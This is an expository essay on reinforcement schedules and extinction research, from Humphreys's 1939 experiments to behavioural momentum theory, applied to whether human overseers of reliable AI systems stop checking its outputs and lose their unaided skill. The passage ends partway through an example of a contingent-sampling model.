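# Reinforcement schedules and the loss of skill in human overseers who have reliable AI help

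## Reinforcement, extinction and the three things an overseer does

A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines which of an animal's or person's actions are rewarded. Much of the interest in schedules is in what happens after the rewards end. When the food stops, a rat that got food for every press of a lever will usually give up sooner than a rat that got food for only some presses. Experimenters have reported versions of this result in animals and people since 1939. It now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because someone who works with a dependable AI system gets a usable answer nearly every time they ask, and the system may later fail or disappear.

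In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant during a short session of fractions or reading questions, then took it away without warning. These participants then solved fewer problems and tended to give up more often than people who had worked alone throughout. The blogger Davi Ottenheimer replied, in flyingpenguin's *Skinner's AI*, that this was an ordinary withdrawal effect, "consistent with eighty years of such operant literature". Operant research, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner pioneered, studies behaviour that depends on its consequences. If Ottenheimer is right, the old experiments should help explain what happens to overseers, the people whose job is to check an AI system's work, correct it or take over from it.

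An overseer does several different things in a working day, and the same AI system puts them on very different reinforcement schedules.

### The terms

Oxford University Press' *Glossary* to a textbook on learning defines a reinforcer as any consequence of a behaviour that strengthens it or makes it more likely to happen again. By this definition, food is no reinforcer for a rat that has just eaten its fill, and praise is no reinforcer for an employee whom it embarrasses into silence. One can identify a reinforcer only by watching how the behaviour changes afterwards, so any claim about what rewards overseers is a guess until someone tests it.

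Under continuous reinforcement, every response brings a reinforcer, while under partial reinforcement only some do. The textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction* classifies partial schedules by the rule that determines which responses are reinforced. On a fixed-ratio schedule of three, every third response is reinforced. Continuous reinforcement is therefore a fixed-ratio schedule of one. On a variable-ratio schedule of three, one response in three is reinforced on average, but the animal can't predict which.

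Ottenheimer's post describes what Liu's participants went through as "variable-reinforcement exposure" near the top and, a few paragraphs later, as a fixed-ratio schedule with complete reliability. The second description fits an assistant that gave the right answer to every request, while the first would mean partial reinforcement. The two schedules are easy to confuse, but they lead to different outcomes in the literature the post relies on.

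Psychologists use "extinction" for both a procedure (ending the reinforcement) and its result (the decline in the behaviour). "The overseer's checking is in extinction" could therefore mean that errors no longer occur or that the overseer has stopped looking for them, which can happen long after the errors end. The procedure also requires that the response stay possible. The lever remains in the rat's box, but pressing it no longer brings food. If the experimenter removes the lever, pressing stops at once, but the rat has learned nothing about levers. An AI system that still takes questions but gives useless answers is like the lever that no longer brings food, while a system that disappears from the screen, as it did for Liu's participants, is more like the removed lever.

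### Humphreys's experiments of 1939

A puff of air to the eye makes a person blink, and if a signal comes before the puff often enough, the person begins to blink at the signal. The American psychologist Lloyd Humphreys gave one group of people the puff after every signal and another group the puff after only half of the signals, in random order. When he stopped the puffs for both groups, the second group kept blinking at the signal for longer.

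Those people had not learned the blink any worse. *Avoidance prone individuals self reporting behavioral inhibition exhibit facilitated acquisition*, a later eyeblink study, lists Humphreys among the experimenters who found no significant difference between the two schedules during training. According to *Resistance to Extinction*, psychologists of the time assumed that more pairings made a stronger and longer-lasting association, but here fewer pairings had made the more durable one. The result was called a paradox for some time.

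Extinction is slower after partial than after continuous reinforcement, a finding later named the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Mellgren (2012), in *Partial Reinforcement Effect*, measures it by how far a response continues after reinforcement stops, and reports "literally hundreds of experiments" on it. When the psychologists Jenkins and Stanley stated the effect in 1950, they added the proviso "all other things equal", which matters because the effect does not always appear. *Resistance to Extinction* mentions occasional reports of faster extinction after partial reinforcement, mostly when there were few training trials, which is relevant to experiments on AI help that last only a dozen problems. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* describes two experiments with mice that failed to find the effect.

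The blink is an odd founding case because it involves classical conditioning, the kind Pavlov studied in dogs. The puff arrived whether or not the person blinked, so blinking did not earn anything. *Resistance to Extinction* describes the evidence for the effect in classical conditioning as contradictory and the effect as weak at best, although the later eyeblink study lists four experiments that found it in human blinks. Most of the support comes from experiments in which the response produces the reward, which are also closer to an office job.

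Humphreys ran a second experiment that year, on what people expect, which Gore (1966) describes in *The Effect of Contingency on Expectation of Reward in Selective Learning*. Seventy-eight people saw a light come on at the left and, before each trial, marked on a sheet whether a light at the right would follow. It always followed for the first 24 trials, and by the end nearly everyone expected it. It then never followed for 12 trials. In the next 24 trials it followed half the time at random, and in the final 12 it never followed. The share of people expecting the light took three trials to fall to 10 percent after the constant series and nine after the random one.

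Everyone went through the constant series first, so by the second extinction they had already seen the light disappear and come back. That alone could have made them slower to stop expecting it. Gore's own experiment avoids this problem because it gave constant reward to one group and reward half the time to another. Stated expectations again dropped faster after constant reward, though they started from a higher level, which makes the two rates harder to compare.

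Another psychologist, Detambel, raised a different objection. Once the second light stopped coming, every guess of "no" was correct, so Humphreys had stopped rewarding one answer and started rewarding the other. Detambel rebuilt the task with two keys and a light. When the key that had been wrong in training became the right one, people abandoned the old key within a few trials, much as Humphreys's participants had. When neither key worked, they moved only towards choosing the two keys equally often, though somewhat faster if the old key had always been rewarded. How fast a behaviour stops therefore depends on whether another behaviour has begun to be rewarded.

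### Checking, relying and working unaided

Suppose an overseer reviews 200 decisions a day from an AI system that handles benefit claims. For each decision, the overseer can look for a mistake, accept it, or put the AI's answer aside and work out the claim alone.

Checking means examining an AI output for errors instead of accepting it, and finding an error is its likely reinforcer. Reliance means asking for the AI's output and acting on it, and a usable answer reinforces it. Solving a problem reinforces unaided work. Persistence belongs with unaided work because it means carrying on without help when success does not come at once.

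These are assumptions about what people find rewarding, and the one about checking is the least certain. An overseer may check because a supervisor is watching, or to avoid blame for missing a bad decision. The *Glossary* would class the second motive as negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour gains strength because it prevents something unpleasant. In an office where each reported error means an hour of paperwork, finding one could act as a punishment for checking. Still, finding an error is the consequence that comes from the task itself, and it is a reasonable place to start.

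Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, and *d* the chance that a check catches the error in a wrong answer. Checking is rewarded with probability *e* × *d*, and acting on the answer is rewarded with probability 1 − *e*. If the system gets one claim in a hundred wrong and the overseer catches four errors out of five, reliance is rewarded on 99 claims in 100, while checking is rewarded once in 125 tries. As the system improves, reliance is rewarded more often and checking less often. This happens even if the overseer doesn't change, because both schedules depend on the same error rate.

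The schedules differ even more for an overseer who doesn't check everything. An unnoticed error looks like a usable answer, so it reinforces reliance just as a correct answer does, at least until a complaint arrives. Suppose the system is wrong one time in ten, the overseer checks a fifth of its answers, and checking catches half of the errors in those. The overseer then notices a mistake in one answer in a hundred, so a mediocre system looks about the same to them as an excellent one.

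The table shows the expected result for each behaviour if the extinction experiments applied directly to overseers. "Intermittent" covers an AI that is sometimes unavailable and sometimes wrong in ways the overseer can notice. "Withdrawn" means usable help has ended.

| Behaviour, with its reinforcer | Reliable AI | Intermittent AI | Withdrawn AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking (an error found) | Close to extinction, since almost every check finds nothing. Checking declines. | Partial reinforcement. Checking continues, and would fade slowly if the AI later became reliable. | No schedule, since there is no output to check. No prediction until the AI returns. |
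| Reliance (a usable answer) | Continuous reinforcement, or nearly. Reliance is high, but would stop quickly if the answers visibly went bad. | Partial reinforcement. Reliance continues, and would take longer to stop after a lasting failure. | Extinction, if the overseer can still ask. Requests die away, sooner after reliable help than after intermittent help. |
| Unaided work (a problem solved) | Almost no schedule, because the overseer seldom works alone. Unaided work is rare. | Partial reinforcement, if some attempts succeed and some fail. The overseer keeps going through failures. | The overseer's own success rate sets the schedule. A history of failing and then succeeding should make for longer persistence. |

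Reliable AI puts an overseer's reliance on continuous reinforcement while putting their checking close to extinction. The claim "AI help is continuous reinforcement" is therefore true of reliance but roughly the opposite of the truth about checking, and it supports no conclusion unless it specifies the behaviour. The same problem arises when AI help is withdrawn. Extinction of reliance means that people stop asking the AI for help. Whether they then work on the problem or skip it is a question about unaided work, and Liu and colleagues measured skipping.

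Strictly speaking, one error per 125 checks is a very thin variable-ratio schedule rather than extinction, and animals will work on thin schedules. *Resistance to Extinction* explains that experimenters get them to do so by starting with a small ratio and raising it gradually, and as a rule the higher the ratio, the longer the behaviour lasts once rewards end. An overseer who began with an error-prone system that improved over several years has had something like that training, and may go on checking for a long time. Someone hired last month to oversee the same system, who has only seen the reliable version, may never pick up the habit.

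Detambel's result, by contrast, gives some reason to expect checking to fall faster than it would if the checks merely found nothing. An overseer who accepts a correct answer without checking loses nothing on that claim and saves a few minutes, so not checking is itself rewarded. This is closer to Humphreys's guessing task, where "no" had begun to be rewarded, than to the task with two dead keys.

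The two kinds of intermittent help also have different effects. If a system is always right but goes offline every Friday, its overseer practises working alone but has no errors to find, so the outages do not help sustain checking.

Reliance on an AI that has given only good answers should fade quickly once the overseer notices it failing. *Resistance to Extinction* reports that, under continuous reinforcement, larger rewards and longer training tend to make extinction faster. A crash or a page of gibberish is obvious, but noticing a plausible wrong answer takes checking, and overseers of a reliable system get out of the habit of checking. If the errors are plausible, reliance might therefore never start to fade.

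Unaided work under reliable AI is closer to what the *Glossary* calls a concurrent schedule than to extinction. Extinction hardly fits because it involves an animal responding and getting nothing, whereas an overseer with a good AI system hardly ever tries to work unaided, and might well succeed each time if they did. In a concurrent schedule, an animal can choose between two behaviours that are rewarded separately, and it mostly chooses the one with the better reward. If typing a request brings the answer in seconds and working it out takes ten minutes, one would expect overseers to work out very little themselves, even if they never found doing so unrewarding.

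### Competence is an ability, not a rate

The table does not cover independent competence, which is how well a person can do the task without AI when trying. Extinction experiments measure a rate of responding, which is how often a subject does something such as press a lever, blink, or guess "yes". They use responses like these partly because the subject can make them at any time. The counts show whether a rat still presses the lever but not whether it still can, although it nearly always can.

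The review article *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2021) concludes that extinction depends on new learning that holds the old behaviour back, and not substantially on erasing what the animal first learned. The evidence for this is fairly firm. The new learning holds the behaviour back mainly in the place where that learning happened. An extinguished response can reappear after just a rest, and it comes back quickly once the reward returns. An overseer whose checking has been extinguished in this sense would therefore still know how to check.

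Skill can also decline while the behaviour continues. Ottenheimer's post identifies the real phenomenon worth studying as the fall in endoscopists' unaided detection rates after months of AI-assisted colonoscopy, along with the decline of manual skills in surgeons and pilots. These endoscopists still look as often as before, but they find less. Eighty years of lever-pressing experiments have little direct bearing on this loss of skill, whatever they may show about giving up.

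The two are easy to mix up in data on problem-solving, because a skipped problem is also an unsolved one. If *s* is the share of problems a person skips and *a* is the share they get right among those they attempt, then the share they solve is (1 − *s*) × *a*. Someone who attempts all of ten problems and gets six right has a solve rate of 60 percent, and so does someone who skips four and gets the other six right. The first person may need teaching, while the second might need only a reason to carry on.

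Liu and colleagues recorded skips separately as a measure of persistence. They considered this measure "independent of ability" because they had told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty. The separation is useful but can't be complete, since someone who has no idea how to divide fractions has more reason to skip than someone who is merely bored. Skipping also inflates the accuracy figure *a*, because people tend to skip the problems they would have got wrong. A cleaner test of competence would give people a good reason to attempt every problem and then count only how many they got right.

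Schedules may still affect competence indirectly. An overseer who stops working unaided also stops practising, and skills that people don't practise can fade. But any such loss would come from the lack of practice, and it could happen just as easily if the overseer had stopped practising for another reason, such as a new rota.

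## Why behaviour rewarded only sometimes lasts longer

*Resistance to Extinction* explains that Humphreys's paradox counted against Clark Hull's influential theory of learning, in which each reward strengthens a habit and extinction builds up an inhibition until it outweighs that strength. Trying to fix the theory by assuming that each unrewarded trial weakens the habit a little makes the problem worse. Gallistel (2012) points out in *Extinction from a rationalist perspective* that an animal on a partial schedule should then need more rewards before it learns to respond, and should stop sooner once the rewards end. In fact, it needs about the same number of rewards and stops later.

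The explanations that followed disagree about what an animal learns from the trials on which it gets nothing.

### Noticing that something has changed

In 1945 the psychologists Mowrer and Jones proposed that extinction takes time because the animal first has to notice that conditions have changed. A rat that got food for every press encounters something new at the first unrewarded press, but a rat that got food for only a third of its presses has already been through runs of unrewarded ones, so extinction at first resembles training. On this account, the animal learns in training what the situation is like when food is available, and it stops pressing when the situation no longer matches.

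*Resistance to Extinction* describes two experiments that support this. Welker and McAuley trained rats to press a bar for food in a box with wood shavings on the floor, a lighted circle above the bar and a steady noise. They then stopped the food for all the rats, but for some they also removed the light and noise and put paper on the floor. The rats in the altered box stopped pressing soonest, and those that lost only the food kept pressing longest. This shows that an obvious change speeds up extinction, though the experiment didn't involve partial reward.

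Dyal and Sytsma gave two groups of animals one session of constant reward and one of partial reward, in opposite orders, and then stopped the rewards entirely (extinction). Both groups had received the same amount of partial reward, but the animals whose partial session came last kept responding for longer. If only the number of failures mattered, the order should have made no difference. Mowrer and Jones's account predicts the result because a partial session is harder to tell from extinction than a constant one.

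The similarity account also has trouble explaining how animals learn after a period without reward. If partial reward slows extinction only because it resembles extinction, these animals should notice the start of constant reward more easily than the start of partial reward. *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, a University of Sydney thesis, reports that earlier exposure to non-reward had no effect on how fast animals learned under either schedule. Similarity may still be part of the explanation, but it doesn't seem to be all of it.

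*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* offers a recent version of the idea, in which the animal works out which hidden cause produces its rewards. If partial reward leads the animal to assign training and extinction to the same cause, it should revise what it knows about that cause instead of learning a separate lesson. The extinguished response should then be less likely to come back after a rest. This prediction would be worth testing, since the other theories give no particular reason to expect it.

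### Frustration

Abram Amsel, an experimental psychologist, explained this persistence through frustration. In his theory, an animal that has come to expect food is frustrated when none arrives, and some of that frustration remains on the next trial. If that trial brings food, the animal associates the frustration with reward. After enough repetitions, frustration becomes a signal to carry on.

Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, describe what should happen when the rewards end. Every trial then frustrates the animal, whichever schedule it was on. The partially rewarded animal has learned to respond while frustrated, so it continues. The animal that always got food has never been frustrated in this situation, so it has not learned to keep responding.

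There is decent evidence that animals act more vigorously when an expected reward does not come. *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) describes the central observation of frustration theory as animals running down a maze faster after such an omission. Gallistel's records show that several mice trained with partial reward pressed a lever faster early in extinction. Neither observation shows that frustration had become a signal for food, which is the part of the theory that explains persistence.

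Failure can frustrate an animal only if it already expects success, so the theory requires enough training for that expectation to form. This fits reports that partial reward can speed up extinction when animals have had few training trials.

### Remembering failures

E. J. Capaldi's sequential theory is similar but relies on memory instead of emotion. At the start of each trial, the animal remembers how the last few turned out. If food follows, that memory becomes a cue for responding. The cue can be quite specific, so "two failures in a row" is a different memory from "one failure".

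The table shows six training runs for each of two rats. One rat finds food on every run, and the other finds it only on runs 3, 5 and 6.

| Run | Always rewarded: what it remembers, and what it gets | Sometimes rewarded: what it remembers, and what it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet; food | Nothing yet; no food |
| 2 | Food; food | One failure; no food |
| 3 | Food; food | Two failures; food |
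| 4 | Food; food | Food; no food |
| 5 | Food; food | One failure; food |
| 6 | Food; food | Food; food |

Extinction starts on run 7. Both rats remember food, so both run, and both find nothing. On run 8 each remembers one failure. The rat that always got food has never run after a failure, so it begins to slow down. On run 5 the other rat found food after one failure, so it keeps running. On run 9 it remembers two failures, as it did when it found food on run 3. By run 10 it remembers three failures, which is new to it but similar to remembering two, so its tendency to run fades gradually.

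If the second rat had instead found food on the first three runs of the day and nothing on the last three, it would still have had food half the time. But no failure would have come before a reward, unless the rat remembered those failures the next morning, so Capaldi's theory would predict hardly any extra persistence. Two animals with the same success rate can therefore differ in how long they keep running without food, because one of them learned that failures end in success. Order also matters in Amsel's theory, since frustration has to come before a reward to become a signal for one.

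Which of the two accounts applies may depend on the time between trials. *Avian Emotions* explains that when trials are seconds or a few minutes apart, a simple trace of the last outcome can survive into the next trial and guide behaviour without any emotion. After a day, that trace should have gone, and the animal would need something longer-lasting. The effect appears in birds with both short and day-long gaps.

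Animals may also forget unrewarded trials over a longer period. *Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect* reports that in experiments with rats, a delay between training and extinction made the effect smaller, which is consistent with forgetting. But forgetting should also have made the partially rewarded rats respond more after the delay, and they did not.

### Both schedules in one animal

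In 1999 Robert Rescorla reported an experiment with pigeons that gave evidence against both Amsel's and Capaldi's theories. Each bird learned that some signals always led to food and others only sometimes did, with both kinds mixed within a session. A trial with an always-rewarded signal therefore often came straight after an unrewarded trial. Any frustration or memory left over from the unrewarded trial would then have preceded food, so it should have become a cue for responding to every signal. Both theories therefore imply that responding to the two kinds of signal should fade at the same speed once food stopped, but it faded more slowly for the partially rewarded signals. Seitz and colleagues list several later experiments with rats that found the same result.

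Mixed designs don't always produce this result. Lowe and colleagues compare a rat experiment that found the usual effect with a human experiment that found the reverse. The rats had a different lever for each signal, while the people had to give the same kind of answer to both. Lowe and colleagues built a computer model in which animals learn to expect the absence of reward as well as its presence, and that expectation can guide their choice between responses. The model reproduces both results, but Lowe and colleagues chose which two experiments to model. It is therefore better evidence that the results can be reconciled than that its explanation is correct.

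Jiao and Harris (2024), in *Learning about trial sequences disrupts the partial reinforcement extinction effect*, tested Capaldi's mechanism more directly. Most experiments shuffle rewarded and unrewarded trials at random, so nobody can tell whether the animals have learned any sequence. Jiao and Harris gave rats a single fixed sequence, which the rats could learn. In one condition the rats learned it and showed no partial reinforcement effect, while other rats showed the effect without having learned the sequence. This is strong evidence against the idea that persistence depends on knowing when a run of failures will end. Jiao and Harris suggest that it may depend on being uncertain whether the next trial will be rewarded.

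Seitz and colleagues proposed another mechanism, that an animal learns to withhold a response when it goes unrewarded. As with most learning, the biggest changes come early, over the first failures. A partially rewarded animal has already done much of this learning when extinction starts, so further failures change its behaviour only slowly. The responding of an animal that always got food drops quickly because it still has all of this learning to do.

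To test this, they trained pigeons to peck a white key while coloured rectangles appeared on a screen. Two of the colours each led to food on a quarter of trials. For one of these, the key was missing on every unrewarded trial, so the bird saw the colour and got no food but could not peck. Extinction was slow only for the other colour, where the key was always present. Amsel's and Capaldi's theories both predict slow extinction for both colours, since the birds went unfed on most trials with each.

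A simpler reading of this experiment, though, is that the birds experienced constant reward with some irrelevant trials in between, because pecking was rewarded whenever the key was present during the altered colour. Any of the theories could be adjusted to treat it that way. The inhibition model also has a flaw, which Seitz and colleagues acknowledge. It predicts that, with enough training, responding on a partial schedule will fall to zero even while rewards continue, which does not happen in animals.

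### Counting the rewards that fail to arrive

In 2000 Gallistel and John Gibbon proposed a theory of rate estimation, in which an animal estimates how often food arrives while a signal is on. When food stops, the animal compares the time that has passed without food to the usual wait. Once the ratio is large enough, it concludes that the rate has dropped.

A simple rule follows. Let *p* be the chance of reward on each training trial. After *n* trials of extinction, the animal has missed *np* rewards on average. If it begins to give up when it has missed some fixed number *k*, then *np* = *k*, and the number of trials before extinction sets in is

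*n* = *k*/*p*

If *k* is 20, an animal that got food every time would start to slow down after 20 unrewarded trials, one that got food a third of the time after 60, and one that got food a fifth of the time after 100. The partially trained animals look far more persistent, but all three slow down after missing 20 rewards. Partial training makes the animal last longer because each unrewarded trial is a smaller loss, not because the animal tolerates more loss.

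Gallistel reports that pigeons pecking at a lit key followed this pattern fairly closely, on schedules ranging from food on every trial to food on one trial in ten. The number of trials to extinction rose in proportion to the number of trials per reward, so the number of missed rewards stayed about the same. The length of the gaps between trials did not affect extinction, though it greatly affected how quickly the birds first learned.

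Chan and Harris (2019), in *The partial reinforcement extinction effect*, found similar proportions in rats. They fitted a curve to each rat's responses to estimate when its responding began to decline. Rats that had been fed on 33 percent of trials took about 3 times as many trials to reach that point as rats fed on every trial, and rats fed on 20 percent took 5 times as many, in line with the rule.

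These ratios are smaller than strict logic would imply. If a schedule rewards every trial, one unrewarded trial proves that it has changed. If it rewards one trial in three at random, a run of unrewarded trials must reach eight before the probability of its happening by chance falls below 5 percent. At one in five, the run must reach 14. Gallistel comes closer to the animals' behaviour by assuming that they must estimate the probability of reward from experience, so that even a long unbroken run of rewards leaves some doubt about whether each reward was certain. In his calculation, the number of unrewarded trials needed to make a change more likely than not grows roughly in proportion to the number of trials per reward.

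#### Trials or time

Rate estimation measures time in seconds, while the rule above counts trials. The difference usually doesn't matter. If a signal lasts *L* seconds, an animal that gives up after the time it would normally take to earn *k* rewards will wait *kL*/*p* seconds, which is again *k*/*p* trials. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change the length of the signal. If each signal lasts twice as long in extinction as in training, an animal that tracks time should give up after half as many trials, while one that counts trials should give up after the same number.

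Bouton, Woods and Todd (2014), in *Separation of Time-Based and Trial-Based Accounts of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, ran two experiments with rats. In one, they matched the partially and constantly rewarded groups on the expected time to a reward, and the partial group still extinguished more slowly. In the other, they let time and trials build up at different speeds during extinction. The partial group was still slower when they plotted responding against the time in which the rats could have expected a reward, but the difference disappeared when they plotted it against the number of trials in which the rats could have expected one. Extinction therefore seemed to depend on the number of trials rather than on time. Chan and Harris, who had also matched their signals for reward per unit of time, came to the same conclusion.

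The question is not quite settled. The mouse experiments in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* that did not find the effect had also matched the rate of reinforcement this way. The Sydney thesis found the effect even when food continued at a much lower rate instead of stopping, and interpreted this as a sign that animals learn both what a trial usually brings and how long a reward usually takes.

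#### Where the rule strains

Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, tested whether the amount of food affects extinction by comparing a signal followed by one pellet with a signal followed by two. The second signal doubled the rate of reward, but responding to both extinguished at much the same speed. Leaving out the food on half of the trials, which halved the rate, did slow extinction.

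They then trained rats with a signal A, sometimes alone and sometimes together with another signal, X. When A alone always brought food and the pair brought it only sometimes, responding to the pair lasted longer. When the pair always brought food and A alone brought it only sometimes, there was no difference, although the chances of reward were just as unequal. This is probably because what the rats had learned from failures with A affected their responding whenever A was present, even with X, while what they had learned from failures with the pair depended on X and did not carry over to A alone. The *p* in the rule therefore has to reflect the failures that the animal connects with the signals present, not just the chance of reward that the experimenter set for each signal.

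The assumption that *k* is fixed is also doubtful. John Nevin, whose own theory comes next, reviewed a range of experiments and counted how many rewards animals missed before their responding fell to half its original level (Nevin, 2012). In all of these data, the count was higher when rewards had been more frequent. Measured in missed rewards, the partial reinforcement effect may therefore reverse rather than just disappear.

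Rate estimation has had mixed success in other respects. *Acquisition and Extinction in Autoshaping* concludes that Gallistel and Gibbon's model gets the general form of the relationships right, but that its detailed predictions differ substantially from the data. Gallistel also admits that his calculation explains why the number of missed rewards stays constant across schedules, but not why it is so large.

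In an experiment with Gallistel's mice, a lever slid into their box for ten seconds before each food pellet. The mice began handling the lever and poking their noses into the food hopper. When the pellets stopped, the poking ended early and abruptly, so the mice had evidently noticed, but they went on pressing the lever long afterwards. Gallistel proposes that looking in the hopper is only worth doing if there is food in it, whereas returning to a place that used to provide food shows whether the supply has come back. If he is right, much of what experimenters record as persistence comes from animals that already know the rewards have stopped.

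### Behavioural momentum

Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, start from reward, whereas the theories so far all start from what failure teaches. They compare behaviour to a moving object. The rate of responding corresponds to velocity, and resistance to change corresponds to mass, which a history of reward in a particular situation builds up. If two pigeons peck equally fast but one has earned more food in the presence of its signal, that pigeon's pecking should be harder to disturb.

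In a typical test, an animal alternates between two signals, one with frequent rewards and the other with infrequent ones. The experimenter then disrupts responding to both, for example by feeding the animal beforehand, and compares how far each falls from its usual level. Responding usually falls less under the signal with frequent rewards. This effect depends on all the food delivered in the situation, including food that arrives regardless of what the animal does.

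If frequent reward makes behaviour harder to disturb, constant reward should make it hardest to extinguish, which appears to contradict the partial reinforcement effect. Nevin proposes that extinction disturbs behaviour in more than one way, and that one of these disturbances is larger when rewards have been frequent.

*Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* prints the extinction equation in a form that Nevin and Timothy Shahan adapted for clinicians. When the response being extinguished is the only source of reward, it comes down to

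log₁₀(*B*ₜ/*B*₀) = −*t*(*c* + *dr*)/√*r*

Here *B*₀ is the rate of responding before extinction, and *B*ₜ is the rate after time *t* in extinction, usually counted in sessions. The rate of reward during training, in rewards per hour, is *r*. The constant *c* is the disruption from breaking the link between response and reward. The constant *d* measures how much the absence of the usual rewards disrupts behaviour. It is multiplied by *r* because losing many rewards an hour is a bigger change than losing a few. The square root of *r* in the denominator is the mass. The full version adds any reward for an alternative behaviour to both the numerator and the denominator, because that reward draws the animal away from the old behaviour and also adds to the mass of every behaviour in that situation.

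The rate of reward, *r*, appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the expression for the speed of decline. Dividing through gives *c*/√*r* + *d*√*r*. The first term shrinks as rewards become more frequent, and the second grows.

For easy arithmetic, suppose *c* is 1 and *d* is 0.01. After two sessions of extinction, an animal used to 25 rewards an hour will still respond at 32 percent of its old rate, and one used to 100 an hour will respond at 40 percent. But an animal that had food for every response, and so collected 900 rewards an hour, will be down to 22 percent. More frequent rewards slow extinction until *r* reaches *c*/*d*, here 100 an hour, and speed it up beyond that. Feeding an animal before a session doesn't take away the rewards it earns during the session, so in that case the term with *d* drops out and more frequent rewards always make responding more persistent.

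This accounts for both findings, but an equation with two adjustable constants can put the turning point almost anywhere. The theory can be shown to be wrong only if someone estimates the constants from some schedules and uses them to predict behaviour on others. *To augment yet not contradict* (2000), a commentary on Nevin and Grace's article, pooled 45 early studies that had varied the amount of reward. It judged that together they challenged the theory both with and without the added terms, and called the expanded version too ad hoc.

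The evidence on reward size is inconsistent. Larger rewards tend to speed up extinction when they come every time, but perhaps not when they are infrequent. In *Resistance to extinction, generalization decrement, and conditioned reinforcement* (2008), pigeons pecked for food that became available every three minutes on average under two alternating signals. Under one signal they got two seconds at the food, and under the other they got eight. Pecking for the larger reward was more resistant to extinction. Momentum theory can accommodate this, because both rewards were infrequent enough for the larger one's extra mass to outweigh the extra loss when it stopped. The experimental design may also matter, since Nevin found that the relation between resistance and the rate of intermittent reward differs depending on whether each animal alternates between schedules or has only one.

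### What training has to include

The theories imply quite different ways to train an animal to persist. For each theory, the right-hand column gives a training history that should produce little persistence if the theory is correct, even though it includes many failures or infrequent rewards.

| Theory | What must happen in training | A history that should not work |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (Mowrer and Jones) | Failures are common enough for extinction to look familiar | Failures early on, then constant reward up to the day extinction starts |
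| Frustration (Amsel) | The animal expects a reward, fails to get it, and then succeeds while still frustrated | Failures before the animal has come to expect anything |
| Sequential (Capaldi) | A reward arrives while the animal remembers one or more failures | Failures at the end of each session, forgotten before the next reward |
| Inhibition (Seitz and colleagues) | The animal makes the response and gets nothing | Failures during which it has no chance to respond |
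| Rate estimation (Gallistel and Gibbon) | Rewards are far apart in time while the signal is on | Failures on trials so brief that rewards still come quickly |
| Momentum (Nevin) | Rewards build up mass without being so frequent that their loss is a great change | Rewards so rare that little mass builds up |

Rate estimation and momentum theory don't strictly require that the animal ever go unrewarded. If the number of rewards per hour is the same, a reward that comes every time after a long wait should produce as much persistence as one that comes quickly a third of the time. But in the experiment by Bouton, Woods and Todd, rats had much the same expected wait under both schedules, and those that had sometimes gone unrewarded kept responding longer once rewards stopped.

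## Whether the effect holds for people making choices

A rat in a conditioning box has little else to do when the food stops, so it loses little by pressing the lever a few dozen more times. People at work usually have alternatives, and how long they persist may depend on how good those alternatives are. Their employer also cares how often they do the rewarded task while the rewards last, a period that researchers studying extinction tend to treat as a preliminary.

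### Two buttons and a choice

Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, measured both. They gave 24 students two unmarked buttons on a screen and asked them to earn as much as they could over 200 trials. One button always paid 8 points. The other, which they called the promoted option, paid an average of 9 points for the first 100 trials. Eleven students got 9 points every time, and the other 13 students got 17 points on half of those trials and 1 point on the rest. For the last 100 trials, the promoted option paid everyone 1 point. After each choice, the screen showed what the student had earned and what the other button would have paid.

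In most earlier experiments, partial reward also meant less reward in total. Here the averages were equal, which removes that problem. During training, the students on constant reward chose the promoted button 92 percent of the time and those on partial reward chose it 68 percent of the time. Once its payoff fell, they chose it 3 percent and 6 percent of the time. Partial reward therefore did make people persist for longer, but compared with constant reward, it led to three more choices of the button in the second hundred after 24 fewer in the first.

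The extinction phase was also harsher than usual. The other button still gave 8 points, and anyone who stayed with the promoted one could see that they were losing 7 points each time. People in Detambel's experiment also left quickly when the other key began to produce rewards, so it isn't surprising that people showed little persistence here.

In a second experiment, with 49 students, Hochman and Erev cut the alternative to 5 points for some and 2 for others. The table gives the share of all 200 choices that went to the promoted button in each experiment.

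| Payoff of the alternative | Constant reward | Partial reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 48% | 36% |
| 5 points | 50% | 34% |
| 2 points | 51% | 58% |

Partial reward came out ahead only when the alternative was poor. The groups were small, and the results did not change steadily as the alternative got worse. Cutting it from 8 points to 5 made no difference to the students on partial reward, but the change between 5 points and 2 was much clearer. Hochman and Erev found the same pattern when the payoffs had a 5 percent chance of switching back or forth after each trial. This setup is closer to working with software that gets worse after one update and better after the next.

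They use these results to explain why laboratory and workplace findings differ. Tree planters, for example, were less productive under partial reward than under constant reward, even when partial reward paid more on average. Planting trees is hard work and slacking off is tempting, so the work lost while rewards continued would have outweighed any gain from persistence after they stopped.

Hochman and Erev also imagine a factory where workers should test each unit they make, and a supervisor who can only watch some of the time. Extinction begins each time the supervisor leaves. They conclude that rewarding only some of the observed tests can work if the test is quick, but will probably backfire if it is demanding. An overseer's check on an AI system's decision could be quick or demanding. Looking up one date in a file takes seconds, while working through a disputed medical history might take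 half an hour, and the overseer could accept the decision at any point during that time.

### Choosing by similar past experiences

Hochman and Erev explain their results with a contingent-sampling model, in which a person looks at how the last few trials turned out, recalls earlier trials that followed the same run of outcomes, and picks whichever option did better on those. The model fitted the data best with a run of four outcomes, but a run of two is enough to show how it works.

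Suppose a student has seen the promoted button give 17 points on the fourth and seventh of nine trials, and 1 point on the others. The last two outcomes were low. Three earlier trials also came after two low outcomes, and they gave 1, 17 and 17 points, an average of nearly 12. The alternative gives 8, so she chooses the promoted button.

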